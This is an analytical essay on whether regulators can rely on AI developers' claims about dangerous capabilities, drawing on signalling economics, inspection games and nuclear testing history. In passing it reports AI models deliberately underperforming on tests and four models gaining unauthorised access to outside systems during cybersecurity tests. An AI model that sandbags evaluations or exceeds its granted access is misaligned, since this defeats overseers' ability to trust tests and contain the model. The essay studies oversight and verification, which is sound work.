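# Can regulators rely on AI developers' assurances about dangerous capabilities?

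## What an assurance is and when it is evidence

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments worry that some of these systems will be able to break into computer networks, help someone design a biological weapon, manipulate people on a large scale or escape their operators' control. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a system has such an ability, because the developer holds the model, its test results and the plans for its successor. Regulators therefore usually have to ask the developer.

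Arms control has long posed the same problem. When a government declares that it has no weapon of a certain type, or that it is not about to test one, other governments have to decide how far to rely on the declaration. They can misjudge this, as the United States did before India's nuclear tests of May 1998.

An assurance is a statement by a developer or a state to an authority that something dangerous does not exist, is not imminent, or will not happen without notice. "We do not have it" is a claim about the present, which someone with access to the developer's models could in principle test today. "It is not imminent" is a forecast, which nobody can test when it is made, though one can examine its basis, such as the developer's training plans and how fast its recent models have improved. "We will not do it without notice" is a promise, which the developer keeps or breaks later. A state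 breaks such a promise by carrying out a surprise test (an unannounced test of a weapon), and a developer does the equivalent when it trains, tests or uses a dangerous system without the promised notice. The authority usually wants to learn about a pending capability, which is a dangerous ability that a developer's current work is likely to produce soon or that one of its unreleased models already has.

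Developers give assurances through several channels. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, contains test results and judgements of risk, so its claims are mostly about the present. The developer makes its promises in its frontier safety policy, where it defines in advance the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, known as capability thresholds, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Developers can also give officials forecasts in private briefings or in testimony to a legislature. The consequences of a false statement depend on the channel. A witness who lies to a legislature may face prosecution, while an executive who is too hopeful in a private meeting may leave no written record that anyone could later hold against the company.

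*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer considers how the model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, tries to get the model to do them, and restricts the model if it succeeds. To forecast a dangerous ability, the developer looks for precursor abilities, which it expects to appear first, and plans to stop or add precautions when it finds them.

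The regulator sees little of this directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a response to this problem. In the report's account, the law trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Outside assessors alone do not solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them work from public information and public products. Such material rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

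The gap is widest for models that a developer uses only inside the company, known as internal deployment. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report citing more than two dozen sources, describes alarm among staff at the two companies. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios story, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders, including regulators, cannot check these insiders' accounts. An official who judges a company by its public products may therefore overlook its most capable models.

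### How an assurance fails

An assurance can fail in three ways: the speaker may know it is untrue, the speaker may be mistaken about the facts, or it may be true when made but become untrue because of later events or decisions. Honesty protects only against the first, so a regulator that has satisfied itself that a chief executive is sincere has not addressed the other two. This is easy to forget because public argument about whether to trust AI companies tends to focus on their sincerity.

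AI developers can easily be wrong about what a model can do because they train it first and discover its abilities afterwards, rather than building them to a specification. Barnett and Thiergart add that testing sometimes doesn't reveal those abilities either. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on predicting a model's abilities before training: "it's like a fun guessing game for us". When a model fails a test, this shows only that the testers did not get it to perform. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation produces false negatives. False negatives also occur when a model fails a proxy task that it could bypass on its way to the real harm, or when it deliberately underperforms.

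How serious this is depends on the danger. For misuse by criminals or hostile states, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the claim that it has elicited enough of a model's abilities, since its testers can use versions without safety training and train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. They see no way at present to justify that claim for harm a model might do on its own initiative. They are even more critical of forecasts. A forecast that a dangerous ability is not imminent assumes that precursor abilities come first, and that the gap in computing power between them and the dangerous ability is large enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting the size of that gap, or even whether it exists. They wrote in 2024, and a record of accurate forecasts since then would weaken their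 case, but a developer would have to produce it.

An assurance can also be wrong because information takes time to spread through a large company. The person who briefs the regulator may not know what a research team found the week before.

An assurance can become outdated even if it was accurate when the developer gave it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want such conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when an assumption stops holding. The same treatment would suit assurances. "No model of ours can do this" is more useful if it is dated, lists the models it covers and the developer has a duty to correct it.

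### When words carry information

Economists call an assurance cheap talk if nobody can check it and the developer loses nothing by giving it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative. In its model, a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. If the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reports only which block the truth lies in.

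A simple example shows why. Suppose a new model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, the developer wants them ten points laxer, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rules it wants and the rules it gets. If developers reported exact numbers, a developer at 60 would report 50, the regulator would learn to add ten, and the developer would then subtract more. A cruder report can stay reliable. If developers say "low" below 70 and "high" above it, the regulator responds with the midpoints, 35 and 85. A developer at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 70 do better with "low", and those above it do better with "high". The reports are therefore honest, but "low"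 covers 70 percent of the scale. Once the developer wants rules 25 points laxer, even a two-word report is no longer reliable, and the regulator learns nothing.

The value of unchecked talk depends on how far the interests of the sender and receiver diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that the sender can reveal everything when they share the same interests, but that talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed. Developers and regulators fall between these extremes. Neither wants a catastrophe, but their interests differ over delay and cost. They differ most when a pending capability is worth a lot of money, which is also when the regulator most needs to know about it.

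The situation is very different if the developer can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples who may stay silent but may not lie. A box holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore discloses how many there are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, and one of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The regulator's best strategy is to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

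This result is attractive to a regulator because scepticism requires no resources. But it holds only if the buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and in Milgrom's version the decision-maker must be able to detect that the firm has withheld something. If a system card doesn't mention a certain hacking test, the regulator may be unable to tell whether the developer ran the test and disliked the result or never ran it, so a developer with bad results can pass for one with no results. A rule that fixes the list of tests in advance prevents this. It also deals with answers that are true but evasive. In Grossman's example, the seller of a one-ounce diamond truthfully says that it weighs "at least one-half ounce". A developer would be evasive in the same way if it truthfully said that no released model has a certain ability when an unreleased one does.

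Penalties for withholding information may not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of discovery makes the seller disclose less often. One plausible explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing. The result may not apply to AI regulation, because a fine paid to the state doesn't compensate buyers, but it is still a reason to work through a penalty's effects before relying on it.

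Most real assurances fall between cheap talk and proof, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the two ends of a continuum. Between them, lying is possible but costly. A costly signal is an act that would hurt a liar more than an honest speaker, and Grossman's warranties work in much this way. A car maker cannot easily prove that it built a car well, but anyone can see a breakdown, so buyers can treat a full warranty as proof of quality and a partial one as a reason for suspicion. A developer could likewise accept full liability for harm from a capability it has said its model lacks. But the worst harms would exceed anything the company could pay, and a warranty that a bankrupt company cannot honor is cheap talk.

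Statements against the speaker's own interest also carry weight. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. The company acknowledged in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, and that four AI models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A company seeking investors has a strong reason to omit such facts, but it also has a legal reason to disclose them, since investors who lose money may sue over a risk it failed to mention. That legal risk makes the specific admissions more believable, but it makes the general warnings about what might go wrong less informative, because a careful lawyer would include them anyway.

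### How far a denial should move a regulator

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a pending capability. Suppose also that developers who have one deny it 60% of the time, and those who don't always deny having one. These numbers are invented but plausible.

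Among 1,000 such developers, 200 would have the capability, of whom 120 would deny it and 80 would admit it. All 800 without it would also deny it. The regulator would therefore hear 920 denials, 120 of them untrue, so a denial lowers the chance that a developer has the capability from 20% to 13%. If inspectors then examined everyone who issued a denial, caught 80% of the concealed cases and raised no false alarms, they would find 96 of the 120. Of the 824 developers with a denial and a clean inspection, 24 would have the capability, which lowers the chance to about 3%.

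The assumed candour drives the first of these results far more than it drives the second:

| Share of developers with the capability who deny it | Chance after a denial | Chance after a denial and a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

If everyone with the capability denies it, a denial carries no information and the regulator's estimate stays at 20%. The inspection still brings it below 5%. For a bare denial to lower the estimate as much as the inspection does alone, developers with the capability would have to admit it four times in five. A regulator seldom has grounds to estimate a company's candour that precisely, and a wrong estimate affects the figures in the right-hand column less.

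Honest developers whose tests miss 60% of dangerous capabilities would produce the same denials and the same 13%. But inspection may catch fewer honest mistakes than lies. Suppose half of the 120 untrue denials are honest mistakes and the inspectors only repeat the developer's own tests. They still catch 80% of the lies but none of the mistakes, so 72 untrue denials go undetected, and the chance that a developer has the capability after a clean inspection is about 8% rather than 3%. Independent verification therefore means a check by someone the developer does not control, using evidence the developer did not select. A clean inspection also becomes less reliable over time. If 5% of the 800 developers who lacked the capability acquire it over the next three months, the 3% becomes nearly 8%, even with no new lies or inspection errors.

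In this example, an admission proves that the capability exists, because nobody without the capability claims to have it. In practice, a developer might falsely claim it, since developers sell powerful AI. If 5% of the 800 without the capability did so, a third of all admissions would be false.

### Inspection and the price of concealment

Candour is an assumption in the table, but developers choose how candid to be, partly by weighing what they would lose by concealing information. Game theorists study such choices with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems in the 1960s.

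The plainest case is a ticket check on a city's trains, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses for Munich. A passenger who pays loses the fare. One who dodges loses the fine, multiplied by the probability of a check. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, dodging stops paying once inspectors check more than one passenger in twenty. A regulator's inspectors may look and still find nothing, so for AI the condition needs one more term. Concealment does not pay when

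inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from concealment.

If the regulator inspects one developer in four and its inspections detect 80% of concealment, a developer that conceals has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter concealment, the penalty must then exceed five times the gain. If a few months of secrecy were worth $100 million, the fine would have to be above $500 million. Whether a law such as California's SB 53 deters concealment therefore depends on the size of its penalties as well as the duties it imposes.

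This form assumes that the offender keeps the gain even if caught, as a fare-dodger keeps the ride. In Avenhaus's arms control version, a state gains only if it escapes detection, so at the same 20% risk of detection the penalty needs to be only four times the gain. AI probably fits the first case better, because a developer keeps what it learned from a secret training run unless the authority can take the advantage away.

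It also matters whether the inspector commits to a policy in advance. Inspections cost money and sometimes raise false alarms, so an inspector who believed that everyone was honest would be tempted to stop, and others would then gain by cheating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can induce legal behaviour by credibly announcing its policy beforehand. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) finds a similar advantage when there are fewer inspections than occasions to cheat. With two periods, one inspection, and a penalty as large as the gain from cheating, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. If it commits to a random schedule like this, the other side behaves legally as long as an inspection remains, and cheats once it has seen the last one take place. If a regulator examines each model only once, just before release,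 the developer can cheat in any later period without being inspected.

The condition applies only to what a developer knows. A fine cannot make a developer disclose an ability it has not discovered, and a fine for concealing bad results gives it some reason not to look for them, so a duty to disclose must come with a duty to test. The regulator also cannot set every term in the condition at will, because detection is limited. Brundage and colleagues say that only the highest of their four levels of audit could rule out significant deception, and they judge that level not yet feasible.

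Where access is voluntary, the developer controls the probability of inspection. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such systems. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute new models, which made this Anthropic's second refusal within a month. A refusal is at least visible, so a sceptical official can assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box. That inference is weaker here, because a company may refuse for reasons unrelated to what its model can do, such as secrecy or a release date.

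## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons tests. Each government made its own public promise to stop while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. No treaty required the moratorium, and no inspectors checked that it was kept. It ended when the Soviet Union announced that it would test again and did so within two days.

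### What each government promised

The Soviet Union was the first to promise a halt, in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. President Dwight Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, complained to the Soviet leader that the halt appeared "in bold headlines", while the "small type" let Moscow test again if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced. The United States held its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

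In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts, none of which yet existed, could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The day after they reached this conclusion, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). Britain made a similar offer, and all three countries then hurried through some last tests.

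The talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. The moratorium therefore began only because the United States kept to its suspension after the Soviet Union had breached the American condition for it.

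Shortly before the one-year American moratorium expired, Eisenhower extended it by two months. According to Time magazine, he overruled objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. By the end of 1959 each government had restated its position, in quite different terms. Britain would not test as long as useful discussions continued at Geneva, according to a chronology that Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies (1961), included in *Nuclear Test*. On 28 August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", according to the New Zealand newspaper Press in *Atom Tests* (1959). Only a Western resumption would free it from the pledge. On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the United States considered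 itself free to test but would not do so "without announcing our intention in advance". It would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments in the meantime.

The Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The United States had promised only to give notice before resuming, and had not said how much. Eisenhower could have announced a test on Monday and held it on Tuesday without breaking his promise. An AI developer that promises to tell a government before it uses a dangerous system leaves the same gap unless it specifies a minimum notice period.

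France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara in February 1960, its second that April, its third in December and its fourth in April 1961.

### The resumption

At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement that the Soviet Union would resume testing. It came during a crisis over West Berlin, whose status Khrushchev wanted to change. The White House (1961) called Berlin a "pretext" and said that the Soviet decision had terminated the moratorium. The first explosion followed on 1 September, above Soviet Central Asia.

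The sources disagree about how many tests followed, partly because they stopped counting at different dates. Menzies listed seven by 12 September, and the White House had announced ten by the middle of the month. Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy Orders Atmospheric Nuclear Tests Resumed* reports that Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, spoke the following March of more than 40 tests in the autumn. Later lists give 57 between 1 September and 4 November, including a 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever. Fourteen of these were smaller than one kiloton, the limit the Geneva scientists had set for detection in the atmosphere. Without them the total is 43, so Kennedy was probably counting the tests that American instruments had detected. Burr and Montford's figure of more than 200 covers both countries over 1961 and 1962.

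On 7 September, American intelligence agencies explained the resumption in Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 11-11-61, available as the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought that Soviet military reasons for testing had grown over time, and that the most urgent was probably work on missile defences. In the spring the Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August it had not done so, and Western firmness over Berlin had given Moscow a political reason to show its strength. The agencies concluded that the Soviet leaders decided to resume "probably in late July", after many months of "contingent" preparations at the test sites.

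An adversary's analysts made these inferences a week after the event, and they admitted that they did not yet know enough about the new tests to say what technical purposes they served. But their account fits the pace of the series. Menzies pointed out that four explosions in six days implied long preparation. The British Foreign Office said, in a statement in the newspaper archive Papers Past, that the Russians "must have been making active preparations while still talking at Geneva".

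### Detecting a test and warning of one

Everyone in the previous paragraph was inferring what had happened earlier from the explosions, which were easy to detect. Realtime 1960s' *Soviets Resume Testing of Nuclear Weapons* records that the White House announced the first one on the day it happened. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban all tests in the atmosphere with no new controls. Menzies explained that they were prepared to rely on existing long-range detection, which did not require anyone to enter or fly over Soviet territory.

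Getting advance warning was much harder. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement shows that the United States learned of it beforehand through intelligence channels. Officials began drafting a reply before the broadcast, and the White House released it about two hours afterward. The decision had probably been made a month earlier.

There had been less definite signs that the Soviet Union might resume testing. Another State Department *Editorial Note* quotes a telegram of April 1961 in which American negotiators at Geneva reported that the Soviet side would not budge "in even the most minute particular". John McCloy, who advised Kennedy on disarmament, concluded that Moscow wanted to avoid a prompt agreement. In the same month the intelligence agencies estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would test during the moratorium. American officials had therefore considered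 the possibility, and McCloy seems to have read the talks correctly, but a government can stall a treaty without intending to test.

Better intelligence about the test sites might not have settled the matter either. Preparations look much the same whether a government intends to test or only wants to be able to. The United States also stayed ready to test. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) postponed American tests to help negotiations while "maintaining the capability and readiness to resume" at any time. None of the promises of 1959 forbade preparation, so a drilled shaft or a rigged tower would not have breached them.

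A public release is an AI developer's closest equivalent to an atmospheric explosion, and everybody notices it. A decision to train a more dangerous model, or to start using one inside the company, is more like the decision of late July 1961. Foreign instruments can collect radioactive debris from a secret test in the atmosphere, but a secret training run produces no such debris.

### Was the Soviet promise false when made?

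The Soviet Union probably did not intend to break its promise when it made it in August 1959, since the Americans estimated that it decided to do so about two years later. Menzies, however, thought that Moscow had treated the whole issue with "complete cynicism" and promised restraint whenever its military had what it needed for the moment. Time's *The Atom* reported that American experts had said something similar about the tests of autumn 1958. Because the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale series, they reasoned that the Soviet Union must have begun planning those tests before it finished the previous ones.

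If the Soviet tests of 1961 also took 18 months to prepare, preparations began around March 1960, half a year after the promise. Soviet lead times may have differed, and nobody outside Moscow could know what Soviet leaders intended in 1959. Still, the evidence better fits a sincere promise abandoned when circumstances changed than a lie from the start.

The Soviet government's conduct in August 1961 is harder to excuse. For about a month after the probable date of the decision to resume testing, its diplomats kept negotiating at Geneva, though they may not have known of the decision, and nobody corrected the promise. The promise had been honest in 1959 but was now misleading, and the government had no duty to say so.

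One reason Moscow gave for resuming tests was that France, a member of NATO, the Western military alliance, had tested four times by April 1961. The Soviet promise referred to "the Western Powers" without naming them, and Khrushchev argued on 9 September that the results of any member's tests went into "the common imperialist NATO pool", according to an American testing chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. This was a reasonable worry but a weak reading of the promise, because France had never tested before 1960 and so could not "resume", and the same Soviet statement named only the American and British governments as partners in a permanent ban. According to Menzies's chronology, the Soviet side first raised French tests at Geneva in March 1961, after three of the four had taken place. On 15 May it threatened to resume testing if France continued. Charles Stelle,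 the acting American negotiator, replied in September that France had not tested since that warning.

The other reason was the crisis over Berlin. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* quotes Khrushchev as saying that his government resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany. The crisis was real, and the West was making military preparations, but the Soviet promise not to test had only one exception, which did not cover this situation.

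A fairer point in Moscow's favour is that it had bound itself more tightly than Washington. The Soviet Union had promised not to test first, while from January 1960 the United States was free to test as soon as it announced that it would. This made the Soviet promise uncomfortable to keep. The United States was also considering new tests. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the subject examined how the world would react to them, and predicted that many governments would expect the Soviet Union to follow.

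### Why the pause held for so long

The moratorium is still evidence that an unenforced promise can work. In the middle of the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years, although their generals badly wanted to continue. Western instruments could not have ruled out small underground tests in that time, and the US intelligence estimate SNIE 11-11-61 left open whether the Soviet Union had carried any out. The lists of Soviet tests published since then show none.

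The moratorium held partly because all three countries had just finished a burst of testing, so they gave up least by stopping at the beginning. Whoever tested first in the atmosphere would also be seen and blamed, and the American analysts thought that the Soviet leaders cared about this. The pressure to test grew as the months passed, but the harm from being blamed did not obviously grow with it, so past compliance was a poor guide to the future. An official who predicted each month that there would be no Soviet test in the next one would have been right more than thirty times in a row before Soviet testing resumed.

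The broken promise also did limited harm. The day after the announcement, the White House (1961) called American weapons "wholly adequate" for the country's defence, and the intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that new designs from the tests could become usable weapons within the next few months, so the United States had time to respond. It could rely on an unchecked promise about tests in the atmosphere because it would notice a breach at once and could recover from it. A regulator can ask whether it could do the same with any assurance from an AI developer. If the developer uses a model only internally, the regulator often would not notice a breach at once.

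Because the United States had kept its promise in good faith, it was less ready to resume testing than the Soviet Union, which had been preparing to break its own. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, gave the order on 5 September. A small underground test followed in the middle of the month, but American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until the spring of 1962. According to the chronology at ICAAD, officials asked on 5 September for cables to be bought immediately, after discussions in July and August that apparently led to no orders. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country could not risk another uninspected moratorium, and that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never take place.

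### The 1963 treaty and later monitoring

The two sides still could not agree on inspection. Underground explosions shake the earth much as small earthquakes do, so American officials wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Burr and Montford, Washington first sought 20 inspections a year but came to regard eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His case shows that a party may resist inspection to hide something other than a violation.

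So the negotiators dropped the ban on underground tests, which they could not verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where each side could watch for violations with its own instruments. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the government kept testing and improved its own monitoring. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which the moratorium had only interrupted. It also made underground testing routine, along with the weapons development that a full ban would have slowed.

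Monitoring has improved greatly since then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its worldwide network of stations already detects tremors, sound in the sea and the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. The network picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. It can detect a test only after the bomb goes off, so it could not have warned anyone of India's tests of May 1998, which India had prepared in secret.

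## India's nuclear tests of May 1998

India exploded five nuclear devices in May 1998, less than a month after its leaders had told a visiting American envoy that he had no reason to worry. Its only previous test was in 1974. No treaty forbade India to test underground, so the United States relied on Indian officials' statements and its own satellite images.

### The American protest of 1995

Late in 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like test preparations at Pokhran, India's test site in the desert of Rajasthan. Declassified American records edited by Burr (2013) show that analysts struggled to interpret the pictures. Cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, and one analyst called the evidence "clear as mud". The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would "backfire".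 President Bill Clinton telephoned Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly". The New York Times published the story on 15 December.

Rao's foreign minister then denied that India had prepared for a test or intended to hold one. Fair (2005) interviewed American officials for *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* and explains why the denial reassured Washington. The government would lose credibility at home and abroad if it tested after such a flat denial, so Rao had probably decided against testing. Washington was right that Rao would not test, but the denial that India had prepared for one was false. State Department analysts wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without authorising one, and Burr confirms that he did this. The American protest may therefore have prevented less than officials believed.

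In May 1996 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, held office for less than two weeks. Its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the scientists to go ahead with tests, then withdrew the order pending a vote of confidence, which he lost. According to Fair, the scientists had put at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft. American intelligence did not detect the explosive, though it reportedly noticed increased activity at the site. That August Vajpayee, by then in opposition, asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he and his party would favour a test.

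### What Indian officials said in 1998

The BJP's manifesto for the early 1998 election promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Best's report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), notes that all the major Indian parties wanted to keep a nuclear option and that Vajpayee had a reputation as a moderate. While campaigning, he sometimes said he would wait for a review of defence strategy. He became prime minister again on 19 March and won his vote of confidence on 28 March. Fair dates the decision to test to 8 April, two days before Vajpayee appointed three people to begin the review.

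Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, met Indian leaders in Delhi on 14 April and asked for a "strategic pause" in testing. Fair reports the first three replies in the table below. The fourth comes from Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia, who travelled with Richardson. Inderfurth testified a month later at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *Crisis in South Asia* (1998).

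| Speaker | What Americans reported hearing | What it literally said about tests | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vajpayee | There was no need to worry, and India would hold a strategic review | Nothing | India would not test before the review ended, which could take years |
| L. K. Advani, home minister | The BJP knew the difference between "campaign rhetoric and the pragmatic demands of governing" | Nothing | The party would not act on its manifesto |
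| Jaswant Singh, a senior BJP politician | There was no cause for concern about Clinton's planned visit | Nothing | India would do nothing to spoil the visit |
| Unnamed senior officials | India would show restraint and "do nothing to surprise us" | India would not test without warning | India would not test without warning |

The Indian foreign secretary, K. Raghunath, then held talks in Washington with Thomas Pickering of the State Department at about the start of May, according to Business Standard's *Talks With Pickering To Focus On Pak Nuclear Plan* (1998). Open Magazine's *India* describes Raghunath as "particularly reticent" about India's nuclear plans. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, also repeated American opposition to testing. According to Best, Indian officials told Richardson and Berger that hasty action was unlikely and that a full review of security policy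 was under way.

On 11 May India announced that it had exploded three devices at Pokhran, and on 13 May it announced two more. Inderfurth recalled in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired American diplomats, that he learned of the first tests when an aide brought a CNN report into his staff meeting. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) of 14 May, spokesman James Rubin accused India of "a campaign of duplicity" in some 20 high-level contacts.

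### Deception, evasion or ignorance

Almost everything known about these conversations comes from Americans, who had just suffered an embarrassing surprise and had a reason to make the assurances sound firm. Rubin refused to give reporters documents or exact words. Inderfurth's account softened over time. Two days after the first tests, he told senators that India had promised not to surprise the United States. In the oral history, which he began recording in 2001, he described "what we took to be expressions of assurances" and said that the two sides had had different things in mind. He may have been more candid by then, or he may have been more polite because relations with India had improved.

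Even so, the evidence that Vajpayee meant to deceive is strong. If Fair's date is right, Vajpayee had decided to test six days before he told Richardson not to worry. Officials from several American agencies told Fair that the BJP government had deliberately misled them. India was also hiding its preparations at Pokhran, but this proves only that the government wanted secrecy, which doesn't require false assurances.

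According to Open Magazine's Indian account, nobody answered the American questions directly, and Vajpayee gave Clinton's envoy an "enigmatic smile" that the Americans interpreted as an assurance. This makes the leaders sound evasive rather than untruthful. Like Grossman's diamond seller, Vajpayee said something true but left out what mattered. A review really was coming, but he knew his visitors would infer that India would not test before it finished, and he let them believe it. Evasion cannot explain a promise to "do nothing to surprise us", however, unless Inderfurth's summary was more definite than the words he heard.

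The Americans made evasion easier by asking for "restraint", which the Indians readily promised. India had, in a sense, shown restraint since 1974 while keeping a test site ready. Inderfurth later contrasted 1998 with the earlier occasion when an ambassador had told the Indians, in effect, "We know what you are about to do". If Richardson had asked Vajpayee whether he had authorised a test, the prime minister would have had to admit it, lie or decline to answer, and Richardson would have learned something even from a refusal.

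After the tests, India claimed that its lower-level officials had not known about them. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) of 15 May, Rubin replied that "we have no way of knowing" whether this was true. The claim is plausible, since Best says a small circle of senior officials and ministers apparently kept the plans to themselves, and Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, says even senior cabinet ministers did not know. Raghunath and his diplomats could therefore have been sincere, but Vajpayee could not have been.

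A leader who wants to mislead another government has good reason to keep his own diplomats ignorant, because they will then sound sincere and cannot let the secret slip. The diplomats are honestly mistaken, but the government's assurance is still false when made. A regulator that deals with an AI company's head of policy can ask who supplied the facts behind an assurance and require the signature of someone who controls training and deployment. This protects against an uninformed representative but not a dishonest leader, and in Delhi the prime minister gave the reassurance himself.

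American officials could not have told from India's assurances alone whether it would test. The government that denied any intention of testing in December 1995 did not test, but the one in power in April 1998 also sounded reassuring and tested the next month.

Pakistan gave a more honest answer a few days later. According to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told the American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, that his government had not yet decided whether to test. This was probably true, and Pakistan tested on 28 May. The answer gave no indication of what Pakistan would decide, and the Americans did not mistake it for a promise. Rubin went on calling a Pakistani test "a live possibility". The Americans also had better information about Pakistan than about India. Thomas Simons, their ambassador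 to Pakistan, recalled that they knew almost to the day how long it would need to prepare a test.

### What the photograph gave away

When Wisner protested in 1995, the Indians asked why the United States thought they were preparing a test. In Clark's account, Wisner showed them satellite pictures of vehicles and equipment moving around Pokhran. The pictures supported his protest but also showed India which signs American analysts looked for.

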